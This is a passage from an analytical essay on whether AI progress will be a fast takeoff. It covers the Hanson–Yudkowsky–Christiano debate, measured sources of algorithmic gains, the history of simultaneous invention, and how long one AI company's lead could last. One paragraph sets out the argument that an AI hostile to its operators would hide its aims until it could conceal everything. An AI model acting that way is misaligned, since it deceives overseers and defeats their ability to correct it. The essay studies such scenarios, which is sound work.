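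The Astral Codex Ten post questions whether the comparison fits. A reactor must replace neutrons at a minimum rate because they disappear, but discoveries remain once made. Any AI that can keep improving itself is therefore past the threshold in that sense, however slowly it improves. A fast takeoff depends instead on whether the next improvement takes more or less time than the last.

### General methods that replace many special ones

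In October 2017, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go after three days of playing against itself. An earlier version had used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both tasks, and it used none of what people had learned about the game.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero's success as evidence for his side. Hanson had expected architecture to matter less than accumulated knowledge of each subject and specialised components from many companies, but one laboratory had done better with a simpler design. Hanson replied that one large advance should barely change anyone's estimate of how lumpy AI progress is, just as one large earthquake should barely change estimates of how often earthquakes happen. He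 said two in a row would be stronger evidence.

The earthquake comparison works because seismologists have long records. People know much less about how often leaps occur in AI. Suppose someone assigns 90% probability to a theory under which such a leap has a 5% chance of happening in any year, and 10% to a theory under which the chance is 50%. If a leap then happens in a year chosen beforehand, the second theory becomes slightly more likely than the first. The evidence is weaker if people searched through many years and games for a striking example, as they probably did here, but it isn't negligible.

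Later developments have counted against Hanson's premises. The 2008 debate included a dispute about Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky dismissed most of it as bogus. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges Yudkowsky obviously right, because modern language models are far more capable than Cyc and don't need its knowledge. It adds that Hanson had partly conceded the point by 2011. Language models learn to translate, write programs and answer legal questions through largely the same training, without anyone building a module for each task. In 2014, Hanson thought software might take centuries to rival human abilities. That was a reasonable guess if people had to write thousands of modules one at a time, but they found a way to avoid doing so.

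A defender of Hanson can reply that broad ability still requires a great deal of detail, and that no single project invented this detail, because language models absorb it from text that millions of people wrote. That supports the claim about detail, but it doesn't show that broad ability must improve one part at a time, because a better training method can improve thousands of skills at once.

### Why a leap needs a neglected opportunity

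Christiano interprets the Go programs differently. Before DeepMind took an interest, a single programmer could set the state of the art in computer Go. When a large laboratory enters such a field, he expects a jump, and he thinks this one was equal to a few years of progress. His general argument has three premises:

1. It is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself.
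2. The slightly worse version is almost as useful.
3. Many people are trying to build it.

If all three hold, somebody will build the worse version first, and the better one will then be only a small step ahead. For example, if an AI could set off a runaway improvement that took a day, an AI from years earlier could probably have set off one that took a month, and the slower one would have happened first. A large jump requires either that nearly everyone has neglected the opportunity or that a slightly worse version is nearly worthless.

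Christiano expects neither in the case of advanced AI, because so much money will be spent looking for improvements. In 2021 he guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research, and he expected this to grow to something like trillions. He said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if, for example, spending jumped from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year, or if people refused for a long time to use AI in AI research and then changed their minds. He thought a sudden takeoff very likely in the second case, because a large opportunity would have built up in the meantime.

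Yudkowsky mainly attacks the second premise. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not just slightly slower aeroplanes. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and 10% of its transactions a year before Bitcoin. The same may be true of an AI that wants to act against its operators. It has good reason to wait while it can hide only 95% of what it is doing and to act once it can hide everything, so a small gain in ability would completely change its behaviour.

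He also thinks that even a well-funded industry may neglect some techniques. The decisive one might come from an unfashionable part of the field, where someone spends a billion dollars before anyone else has spent a hundred million. Christiano finds this unlikely because most applications of AI use the same underlying methods, so a technique that greatly improved general problem-solving would be valuable in too many of them to go unnoticed.

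Coding assistants have so far developed much as Christiano predicted. When OpenAI released an early one, Codex, in 2021, he called it almost useless and expected a series of slightly better ones that would eventually make programming much faster. Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two years would surprise him very much, so the result hardly counts against him. Their forecasts were generally hard to test against each other, because Yudkowsky also expects steady trends until the very end.

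Christiano is not very confident in his view. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he puts the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test of world output, at about one in three. He has also put the chance of something like Yudkowsky's more extreme scenario at 10–20%. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave Christiano's slow takeoff a 69% chance, about four points lower than before the debate.

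### Where the gains in language models came from

Researchers can test part of this dispute by rerunning old methods and measuring how much each later change helped. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which changes were responsible. They trained small models with and without various improvements and compared the computing each needed to reach the same performance.

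Most of the improvements individually raised efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, but a small model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older design.

Two changes matter much more in large models. One is the switch from the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The other concerns how developers divide their computing between a larger model and more training text. An influential analysis in 2020 favoured larger models, but in 2022 DeepMind researchers found that both should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gains from these changes for models of the size that developers were training in 2023:

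| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a log scale because the gains multiply. The total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5, and the missing part could come from many small improvements, especially in the choice of training text, which the experiments did not cover. Even if all of it did, the Transformer would account for 59% of the overall gain, and both changes together for 72%. This is strong evidence against Hanson's claim that architecture makes only a modest difference.

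The Transformer's 352-fold gain built up over time, because its advantage over the LSTM grows with the amount of computing. In the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a low standard of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to the larger models of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. That is about four years of progress at the average pace Ho and colleagues estimate, 2.83-fold a year. Four years is a long time in AI, but it would not count as a substantial jump by AI Impacts' ten-year standard.

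The rest of the gain came as developers spent more. The computing used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this alone raises the advantage of modern Transformers over LSTMs by about 63% a year. Algorithmic progress measured against an LSTM would therefore look rapid and steady even if nobody had invented anything new, but the same models would show no progress when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A smooth curve is poor evidence for many small steps, because one large invention and a growing budget can also produce it.

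These figures are extrapolated a very long way. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, and the 2023 estimate assumes more than a million times as much computing as the smallest runs used to fit the trend. The two large changes still account for most of the measured gain if the difference between the two designs' rates of improvement is 25% larger or smaller than estimated, but the exact factors could change considerably. More careful tuning might also improve the LSTM's results. The analysis stops in 2023, so it leaves out later gains from training models to reason at length before they answer.

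The results support Hanson's view that progress in algorithms seems to follow progress in hardware. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growth in computing may explain most of the algorithmic gains. For a very small model, all the algorithmic progress of the period may have amounted to only a factor of 20, less than the improvement in hardware over ten years.

This makes the scenario Hanson attacks less plausible, since it begins with a small team with few resources finding a powerful new architecture. If the architecture resembled the Transformer, the team would gain little from it and might not even notice its potential. A company with enormous computing power would be much more likely to recognise such an invention and would gain far more from it. The invention could put the company years ahead of its competitors, provided none of them made the same discovery at about the same time.

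## How often inventions are made by several people at once

People who doubt that one AI project could run far ahead often appeal to the history of invention. Their argument has two premises:

1. Two or more groups usually make an important invention independently and at about the same time.
2. Important advances in AI will follow the same pattern.

If both premises are true, a company that finds a successor to the Transformer will not be the only one to have it for long. The first premise is historical, and scholars have been collecting evidence for it for about two hundred years.

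Simultaneous invention occurs when two or more people or groups independently make the same discovery at about the same time. Sociologists call such a discovery a "multiple", though the term is sometimes used more loosely. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999), for example, requires the discoverers to work independently but describes their discoveries as only "often" simultaneous.

The laws of heredity illustrate the difference between simultaneous discovery and rediscovery. Gregor Mendel published them in 1865, but biologists took almost no notice. In 1900, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak each found them again within a few weeks of one another, so the three discoveries were simultaneous, but all were rediscoveries of Mendel's work.

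Copying does not count as multiple invention. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but according to Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Hancock apparently started only after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber. Joint work does not count either, so the transistor, which three physicists at Bell Labs built together, is a single invention.

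### From Kroeber to Merton

The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber argued in 1917 that discoveries depend on the state of a civilisation and hardly at all on who happens to be alive. He thought other biologists would have announced Mendel's laws within a year if de Vries, Correns and Tschermak had never looked at heredity. Five years later, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, oxygen, the planet Neptune, photography and natural selection.

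By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had gathered 261 examples of discoveries made independently by more than one person. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) observed that this pattern had itself been discovered independently many times. Macaulay, Engels, Einstein and many others had pointed it out, and each generation seemed to discover it afresh.

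Merton also made a much stronger claim, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". He thought that most discoveries credited to one person would have been made by others too, if they hadn't stopped working on the problem once the result was public. One piece of evidence was that Henry Cavendish left many of his findings unpublished, and other scientists later made the same discoveries. Merton also took scientists' great concern about priority as a sign that they expect rivals, as the historian John Hedley Brooke explains.

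The stronger claim, that somebody else would soon have made any given discovery, is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can say this even about discoveries that only one person made. Merton believed that other scientists would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of them to do the work of one genius. An exceptional research group could therefore be far ahead overall even if it had a rival for every result.

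### Bell and Gray

The telephone is the most famous case. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell applied for a patent on a device that sent speech along a wire by varying an electric current. A few hours later, Elisha Gray filed a caveat for a similar device. A caveat was a notice that entitled an inventor to hear of any rival application so that the two could dispute who was first.

Bell and Gray both built on earlier work. Philipp Reis had built a transmitter in 1860, and Bell said that Hermann von Helmholtz's apparatus for producing vowel sounds had prompted his own experiments. Thomas Edison was working on the same problem. Bell didn't get his telephone to work until March, after he had filed for his patent, and Gray's receiver was better than the one Bell designed. The Supreme Court eventually upheld Bell's patent, but three of the seven justices dissented in favour of another claimant,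 Daniel Drawbaugh. Mark Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), which recounts this history, concludes that Bell owes his fame as much to courts and customers as to his work in the laboratory.

Even this case is hard to classify. Potter was unsure whether Gray had seriously tried to develop a telephone or had only described one. Gray was certainly close behind, but the few hours between the two filings don't show how far apart the two inventors were in building a working telephone.

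### Inevitable or coincidental?

Kroeber argues that an invention becomes nearly inevitable once its ingredients exist. Lemley gives several reasons why different people would then make it at about the same time. New demand leads many people to work on the same problem. When a part such as a battery suddenly becomes cheap, the same devices become practical for everyone. Most inventions are also small steps from earlier ones, and physics allows only certain designs to work.

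Potter (2026), in *Technology as a Search Problem*, helps explain why shared knowledge matters so much. He quotes a rough estimate that if a technology can use or ignore each of the regularities described by the 272 named equations Wikipedia listed, there are more possible combinations than atoms in the observable universe. Two people searching at random would never arrive at the same invention. But nineteenth-century inventors of flying machines all knew that they needed lifting surfaces, propulsion and a means of control, so they had far fewer combinations to search.

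The rival explanation gives chance a larger role. Many people attempt many possible discoveries, each attempt has a small probability of success, and occasionally two people make the same discovery. Raindrops falling at random on a pavement follow a similar pattern. If there are as many drops as paving stones, some stones get two or three drops and others stay dry.

If each possible discovery is made *μ* times on average, the Poisson distribution gives the proportion made exactly *k* times as *μ*ᵏ*e*^(−*μ*)/*k*!. The table shows these proportions for four values of *μ*.

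| Average successes per possible discovery | Nobody makes it | One makes it | Several make it | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 6% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3% | 96% | 97% |

If possible discoveries have an average of one discoverer each, 42% of the discoveries people make are multiples, made by more than one person, but 37% of possible discoveries are never made. So a long list of multiples doesn't show that discoveries are inevitable. For discoveries to be nearly inevitable, the average has to be around five, and then discoveries made by only one person would be very rare. Merton could reply that single discoveries look common only because publication of the first discovery stops the people who would have been second and third.

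The number of discoverers in each multiple provides a rough check on the model without a count of the discoveries that nobody made. With an average of one, 70% of multiples should have two discoverers, 23% should have three and 7% should have more. With an average of two, the figures are 46%, 30% and 24%. In Ogburn and Thomas's list, about 60% of the entries have two people or teams, a little under a quarter have three, and about one in six have four or more. This is closer to the prediction for an average of one, but with more large groups than the model predicts. Some problems probably attracted far more attempts than others, which the simple model ignores. Historians are also more likely to record a discovery as a multiple if it had seven claimants than if it had two.

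The two explanations are compatible. The available ingredients could determine which discoveries are possible and how many people attempt them, while chance decides who succeeds. Historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. Merton thought discoveries were inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had identified. He warned that if a funder reduced the number of groups working on a hard problem to one, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable".

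### What is wrong with the lists

The most basic of the lists' three main weaknesses is that they contain only multiples. Lemley cites Ogburn and Thomas to support his claim that almost every significant technology is invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time. But nobody can calculate a rate from 148 multiples without also counting the singletons.

Compilers also have to decide when two inventions are the same. Ogburn and Thomas left out the circulation of the blood because William Harvey's account went so much further than Andrea Cesalpino's. Yet they included the principle of hydrostatics, crediting it to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived some 1,800 years later.

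Whether the light bulb was a simultaneous invention depends partly on whether related but different inventions count as the same one. Lemley writes that William Sawyer and Albon Man invented it and that Edison merely found a better filament, made of bamboo. John Howells and Ron Katznelson dispute this in IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011). They point out that the Supreme Court case Lemley cites went in Edison's favour, upholding a ruling that Sawyer and Man's patent was invalid, and that Sawyer and Man's lamps lasted only a few hours. Lemley replied by describing invention as "sequential improvement". In *Rebuttal Finale*, Howells and Katznelson answered that a series of related but different inventions is not simultaneous invention.

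The distinction between improving on a published invention and working on the same thing independently is sound, and it matters for AI. An inventor whose rival improves on the published invention has had a lead for as long as the improvement took, but the lead may be very short if the rival was already working on the same thing. The light bulb is still a better example of simultaneous invention than this dispute suggests, because Joseph Swan developed one in England and Edison later merged his British business with Swan's.

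The inventors' independence is often doubtful too. Werner von Siemens may have taken the idea for an electric tram from the Russian inventor Fyodor Pirotsky, but Potter could establish only that Siemens had access to a publication about Pirotsky's work.

### Counting from a complete set

A better method is to start with discoveries that nobody selected for having several discoverers. Potter took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked for other inventors of each. He counted an earlier description only if the mechanism could plausibly have worked, and he tried to exclude copies. For 105 inventions (55%), he found at least one other description, serious attempt or success. For 72 (38%), more than one group had succeeded or nearly succeeded. For example, seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another.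 The overall rate of multiple invention changed little between 1800 and 1970, and it was similar for electrical, chemical and mechanical inventions.

Ordinary research gives much lower figures. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, brings several estimates together:

| Evidence | What counts as a multiple | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 1,947 academics, 1966 | Someone else publishes first | about 2.5% of projects |
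| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Separate teams work on closely related proteins | 2.9% of proteins |
| New terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Several papers introduce the term in the same year | 5.6% of terms |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | The patent office has to decide who invented first | 0.02% of applications |

The first figure is Clancy's extrapolation from the 1.2% of academics who said somebody had already beaten them on their current project. The third is probably too high, because one author may have written several of the papers. The protein figure is the most reliable, since researchers deposit nearly all such structures in one database, usually before publication.

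Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation at the business school INSEAD, found a way to identify multiples automatically. When two teams make the same discovery, later authors tend to share the credit by citing both papers together in the same brackets. Bikard searched for pairs of papers habitually cited this way and found 10,927 of these "idea twins", which journals had often printed back to back. That is few compared with the 29.3 million papers in the medical database PubMed, but most papers could not qualify because the method requires several citations and the full text of the citing papers. The method also works only for science. Bikard explains in INSEAD Knowledge that scientists can share the credit for a discovery, whereas the patent system doesn't allow separate teams to do so.

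Lemley says that between 90% and 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors, not copiers. Simultaneous invention could still be very rare, because lawsuits arise only where two parties already use similar technology. The figure therefore excludes the many patents on things that nobody else came close to inventing.

The difference between 3% and 38% is probably due mainly to importance. Potter's inventions are among the most consequential in history, and important problems attract more people. In structural biology, the most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others.

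Clancy calculates that if one researcher misses a discovery and someone else has a 2–3% chance of making it each year, the chance that nobody makes it within twenty years is between 54% and 67%. At 10% a year, it falls to 12%. He concludes that central ideas have plenty of backup, while peripheral ones have very little. He is most concerned about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are looking for them.

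The Cold War provides some evidence that scientists who cannot read one another's work don't reliably make the same discoveries. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years, and nobody he asked in the United States could help. When contact with Soviet mathematicians resumed, he learned that they had done a great deal of work on such problems. But American mathematics as a whole changed less than one would expect if most Soviet results had been new to it, perhaps because the most important ones had already reached the United States or been discovered there independently.

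### How far apart the discoverers are

For a major invention, the chance that a second group independently succeeds or comes close is around 40%. Lemley's estimate of "almost all" is too high. The true figure may still be above 40% if other groups often stop work when they hear of the first success.

When more than one person makes a discovery, the gap between the first two is usually short. Kilby and Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines within about a year of each other. Ogburn and Thomas give usable dates for roughly 130 of their cases. In about 40% of these, the first two discoverers made the discovery in the same year, and in about half they were no more than two years apart. In roughly a quarter, the gap was ten years or more.

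These dates are rough, and they variously refer to an idea, a publication or a working machine. They also cover only inventions that were also made by somebody else. For the other 118 inventions in Potter's count, nobody knows how long the inventor's lead would have lasted if the invention had stayed secret.

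## Whether rivals would stop one AI project from running far ahead

A lead is useful to an AI company only while it lasts. Many people who doubt that one project could leave all the others behind expect any lead to be short, for these reasons:

1. The leading projects share most of the knowledge that the next advance requires.
2. So several of them will make the advance at about the same time.
3. A project that makes it slightly before the others gains no decisive advantage.
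4. So no project will get far ahead.

The history of invention gives the second step some support, since for about 40% of major inventions, another inventor also succeeded or came close. The first step depends on how well AI companies keep secrets, and the third depends on how fast AI is improving.

### Trading, copying and hoarding

Hanson thinks AI projects gain more by trading with others and copying them than by working alone. In a December 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, which the two later published as a book, he pointed out that a new technology usually appears in many designs and then converges on one. Some early cars, for example, ran on steam. Once most builders use similar designs, an improvement to one product also fits the others, and anyone who keeps an unusual design misses out on these shared improvements.

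Hanson added a financial argument in 2014 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. A project that isolates itself stops others from building on its work, but it also gives up the revenue from selling it. A rival that sells its inventions can use the money to develop more of them.

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, an Overcoming Bias post summarizing a 2011 debate, Hanson set out what a single team would need to get far ahead of its rivals. It would have to discover something about thinking in general that let its AI find further insights faster than the combined efforts of all the teams that share their results. The AI would probably have to do this repeatedly. Then, within weeks, it would have to learn more about the world than everyone else knows. Fast computer chips would not give it an edge, because every competing AI would have them too.

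If the other teams do not share their results, the leader can stay ahead of each of them without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Suppose everyone knows 100 useful techniques, the leader has 10 secret ones, and each of five rivals has 8. The rivals may have 40 secret techniques between them, but each can use only 108, while the leader can use 110.

The financial argument has also weakened, because a company can sell the use of an AI system without revealing how it made the system. Search engines have earned money this way for decades. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July 2026. Both companies keep much of their training method secret.

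### Why countries stay roughly level

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asks why the country that knows the most doesn't pull further ahead every year, if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge. His answer is that knowledge crosses borders. When he was writing, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, largely because China could easily import what other countries had already worked out.

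The ancestors of humans moved steadily further ahead of chimpanzees. Genes that improved human brains never entered the chimpanzee gene pool, so the chimpanzees could not catch up. A technological gap also opened between human societies that had almost no contact. By 1492, Europeans had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, and no state in the Americas had any of them.

Whether one AI project could run far ahead depends partly on whether its discoveries spread to rivals, as discoveries spread between countries, or stay inside the project, as adaptations stay within a species. In 2008, Yudkowsky expected them to stay inside because AI designs differed so much. He argued that two AI systems that had each learned what an apple is would store the concept in incompatible forms, and that a third system could learn about apples from scratch more easily than it could import either version. Hanson replied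 that visionaries always build incompatible prototypes and that commercial developers would try much harder to follow common standards.

Hanson was closer to the truth about designs. The leading language models are nearly all Transformers, so a technique that improves one will probably improve the others. By 2013, Yudkowsky had noticed that chess programs improved faster once their programmers published the code and shared algorithms, and he now considered Hanson's scenario "not completely unthinkable".

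But a company with a compatible design can refuse to share. Yudkowsky imagines a trick that gives its discoverer superintelligence five seconds later. A rival is unlikely to find the same trick in that time, and the discoverer would be foolish to sell it, even for a billion dollars. He doesn't consider this case plausible, but it shows that secrecy becomes more attractive the faster a project can use its own discoveries. He leans towards a single winner mainly because he expects self-improvement to bring very large returns.

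Yudkowsky described two extreme outcomes, one in which a single project wins and one in which progress is spread across the whole world. The AI industry of 2026 has features of both:

| | Single winner | Worldwide progress | AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading projects | A few | Very many | A few |
| Designs | Too different to share improvements | Similar | Similar |
| Research | Mostly secret | Mostly sold or published | Companies publish many results but few training methods |
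| Small leads | Grow into large ones | Shrink as others catch up | On public tests, rivals often catch up within weeks |

### Three discoveries that two companies made

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the same kind of discovery three times in six weeks.

On 26 October, each company said that one of its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is met, where each condition offers up to three alternatives. Under the hypothesis, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed positive *c*. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows in proportion to *n*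 log log *n*/√(log *n*), which eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed positive *c*.

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the unsolved P versus NP problem. They proved that no formula or procedure of manageable size that uses only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a matrix quantity similar to the determinant. In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

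On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) does not name the algorithms or describe the methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two companies found the same weaknesses.

The announcement dates are weak evidence of how close together the discoveries were. A company with an unpublished result has a strong reason to release it as soon as a competitor announces the same one, and the companies had agreed on the date of the cryptography statement. The timing of the Exponential Time Hypothesis discoveries is better documented. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human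 input. That was ten days before OpenAI's announcement, so the model did not get the idea from OpenAI's published proof. OpenAI's manuscript is dated 25 October, but its model may have found the proof earlier.

The two companies were still connected in several ways. Both train large language models by similar methods on much of the same scientific literature and check proofs with the same software, Lean. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and researchers continue to move between AI companies. On 6 October, OpenAI had also released hundreds of solutions to open problems, which made it obvious that models could now settle famous questions in this field. This may have encouraged Anthropic to try more of them.

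A sociologist counting multiples would exclude any discovery that depended on contact between the discoverers. But a rival that catches up by hiring one of the leading project's employees limits its lead as much as a rival that makes the discovery independently. How rivals catch up does affect how long the companies will stay level. Better security might let one company pull ahead if the others rely on leaks, but not if they all make the same discoveries because they have the same ingredients. AI could itself reduce leaks by replacing researchers, who can leave for a competitor.

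### How much these cases prove

OpenAI has announced far more discoveries alone than the three shared ones. *Open No More* (Fortnow 2026) describes OpenAI's 6 October release of 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. They included a much faster way to multiply matrices and a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography on 30 November. As with older lists of multiples, the shared cases alone are not enough to work out how often discoveries are shared. The unshared cases do not show that a rival was far behind either, because it had little reason to finish a proof that OpenAI had just published.

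Simultaneous discovery is probably also more likely in mathematics than in AI research. Companies can all work on the same famous theorems and check their proofs in Lean, but nobody has a list of the ideas that will produce the next large improvement in AI, so companies may search in different places. The three cases are therefore better evidence that the companies' models are about equally capable than that the companies would all think of the next idea as important as the Transformer.

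Reasoning models are a more direct example. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not explain the training in detail. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and published its method. DeepSeek knew from o1 that the approach worked, which was valuable even without the details.

Once someone publishes a method, others can catch up quickly. Within two days of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, according to Computational Complexity. Physical projects take longer. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States.

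### A disputed discovery in biology

It can be very hard to tell whether an AI made a discovery independently. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), he did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

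Anthropic told the New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026). If so, a university group and a company's AI made the same discovery simultaneously. Any information that did pass between them went from a customer to an AI company.

That second possibility would weaken the argument that leaks keep projects level, because leaks need not be equal in both directions. A company with many scientists among its customers could in principle learn from all of them while revealing little of its own research, though there is no good evidence that Anthropic did this.

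### How close the companies are now

The leading companies are very close on public tests. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. The previous record was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gap represented about four months of progress. Epoch AI reported on 17 November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that OpenAI's newer model had roughly tied Fable 5.2, so Anthropic's clear lead on this index lasted about a week.

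Google is also close. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index on 28 October (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). Three weeks later, it ranked the new Gemini 4 Neon third, behind the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

A company can spend heavily and still fall behind. Meta plans to spend up to $145 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Its Muse Wonder model scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2, though Meta also has a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full.

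Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. The best are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months. The gap can be much larger on a particular skill. *Import AI 476* (Clark, 2026) reports a test of what people can infer from pictures and videos, such as whether another book would fit on a shelf. People scored 93.1, GPT-6 Astra 53.6, and two Chinese open-weight models 26.8 and 25.5.

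All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, which may matter most. An unreleased model wrote OpenAI's October manuscripts. On 21 October, Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) suggested that Claude might not be as good at proving theorems as that model. This was a reasonable guess about the public version of Claude, but Anthropic's internal model had already found its algorithm for 3-SAT, and outsiders had no way of knowing.

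Rumours are no more reliable as evidence of a company's progress. In September, a rumour spread that an Anthropic model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Fortune (2026) reported that it had not, and that OpenAI had made an announcement of its own. A company could hold a large secret lead for some time before anyone outside it noticed.

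### What a three-month lead is worth

Even if the gaps between projects stay short, their importance depends on how fast AI improves. If one project is *L* months ahead of another and the capability of both doubles every *T* months, the leader has 2^(*L*/*T*) times its rival's capability.

| Time for capability to double | Advantage from a three-month lead | Advantage from a one-week lead |
|---|---|---|
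| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.01 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 1.03 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 1.05 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 week | about 8,000 times | 2 times |

A three-month lead is almost negligible when capability doubles every year, but when capability doubles every month, it gives the leader eight times its rival's capability. The same lead can therefore become decisive as progress speeds up.

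Yudkowsky describes a takeoff in which a project only seven days ahead gains enough power to shut down its competitors. If capability doubled every month, a seven-day lead would give an advantage of less than 20%, which would not be enough, but if it doubled every day, the advantage would be 128-fold. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he has defined a fast takeoff as one that takes weeks or hours. At that speed, almost any lead in time would be a large lead in capability.

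Some AI abilities are already doubling fast enough for a three-month lead to be significant. Clark reports on TasteVal, a benchmark of how well models design experiments in AI research and interpret the results. The best models' score has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). At this rate, a project three months ahead would score twice as high as its rival, or between 1.5 and 3.4 times as high across the confidence interval. TasteVal covers only eight tasks and one part of research, so it doesn't measure AI capability as a whole.

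A factor of two would not be enough for a local explosion. Suppose a company does a fifth of the world's AI research, and its progress is proportional to its effort multiplied by the capability of its systems. To match everyone else combined, it needs systems four times as capable as theirs. A three-month lead provides that advantage if capability doubles every month and a half. A company doing a tenth of the world's research would need a ninefold advantage, so with the same lead, capability would have to double slightly more than once a month.

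These figures assume that the gap stays at three months as progress speeds up, which is probably the most important assumption in the dispute. If capability doubled monthly instead of yearly and rivals could also copy twelve times as fast, the gap would shrink to about a week and the leader's advantage would stay at 1.2 times.

I expect the gap between the leader and its rivals to shrink somewhat in calendar time while becoming more valuable. AI that speeds up invention should also speed up copying, and a copier starts with more clues, such as a working product and public demonstrations. But a rival still has to acquire chips and electricity, and faster research does not make employees with secrets change jobs twelve times as often. The leader can also stop releasing its best systems, which leaves competitors with much less to copy.

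### Racing at the front

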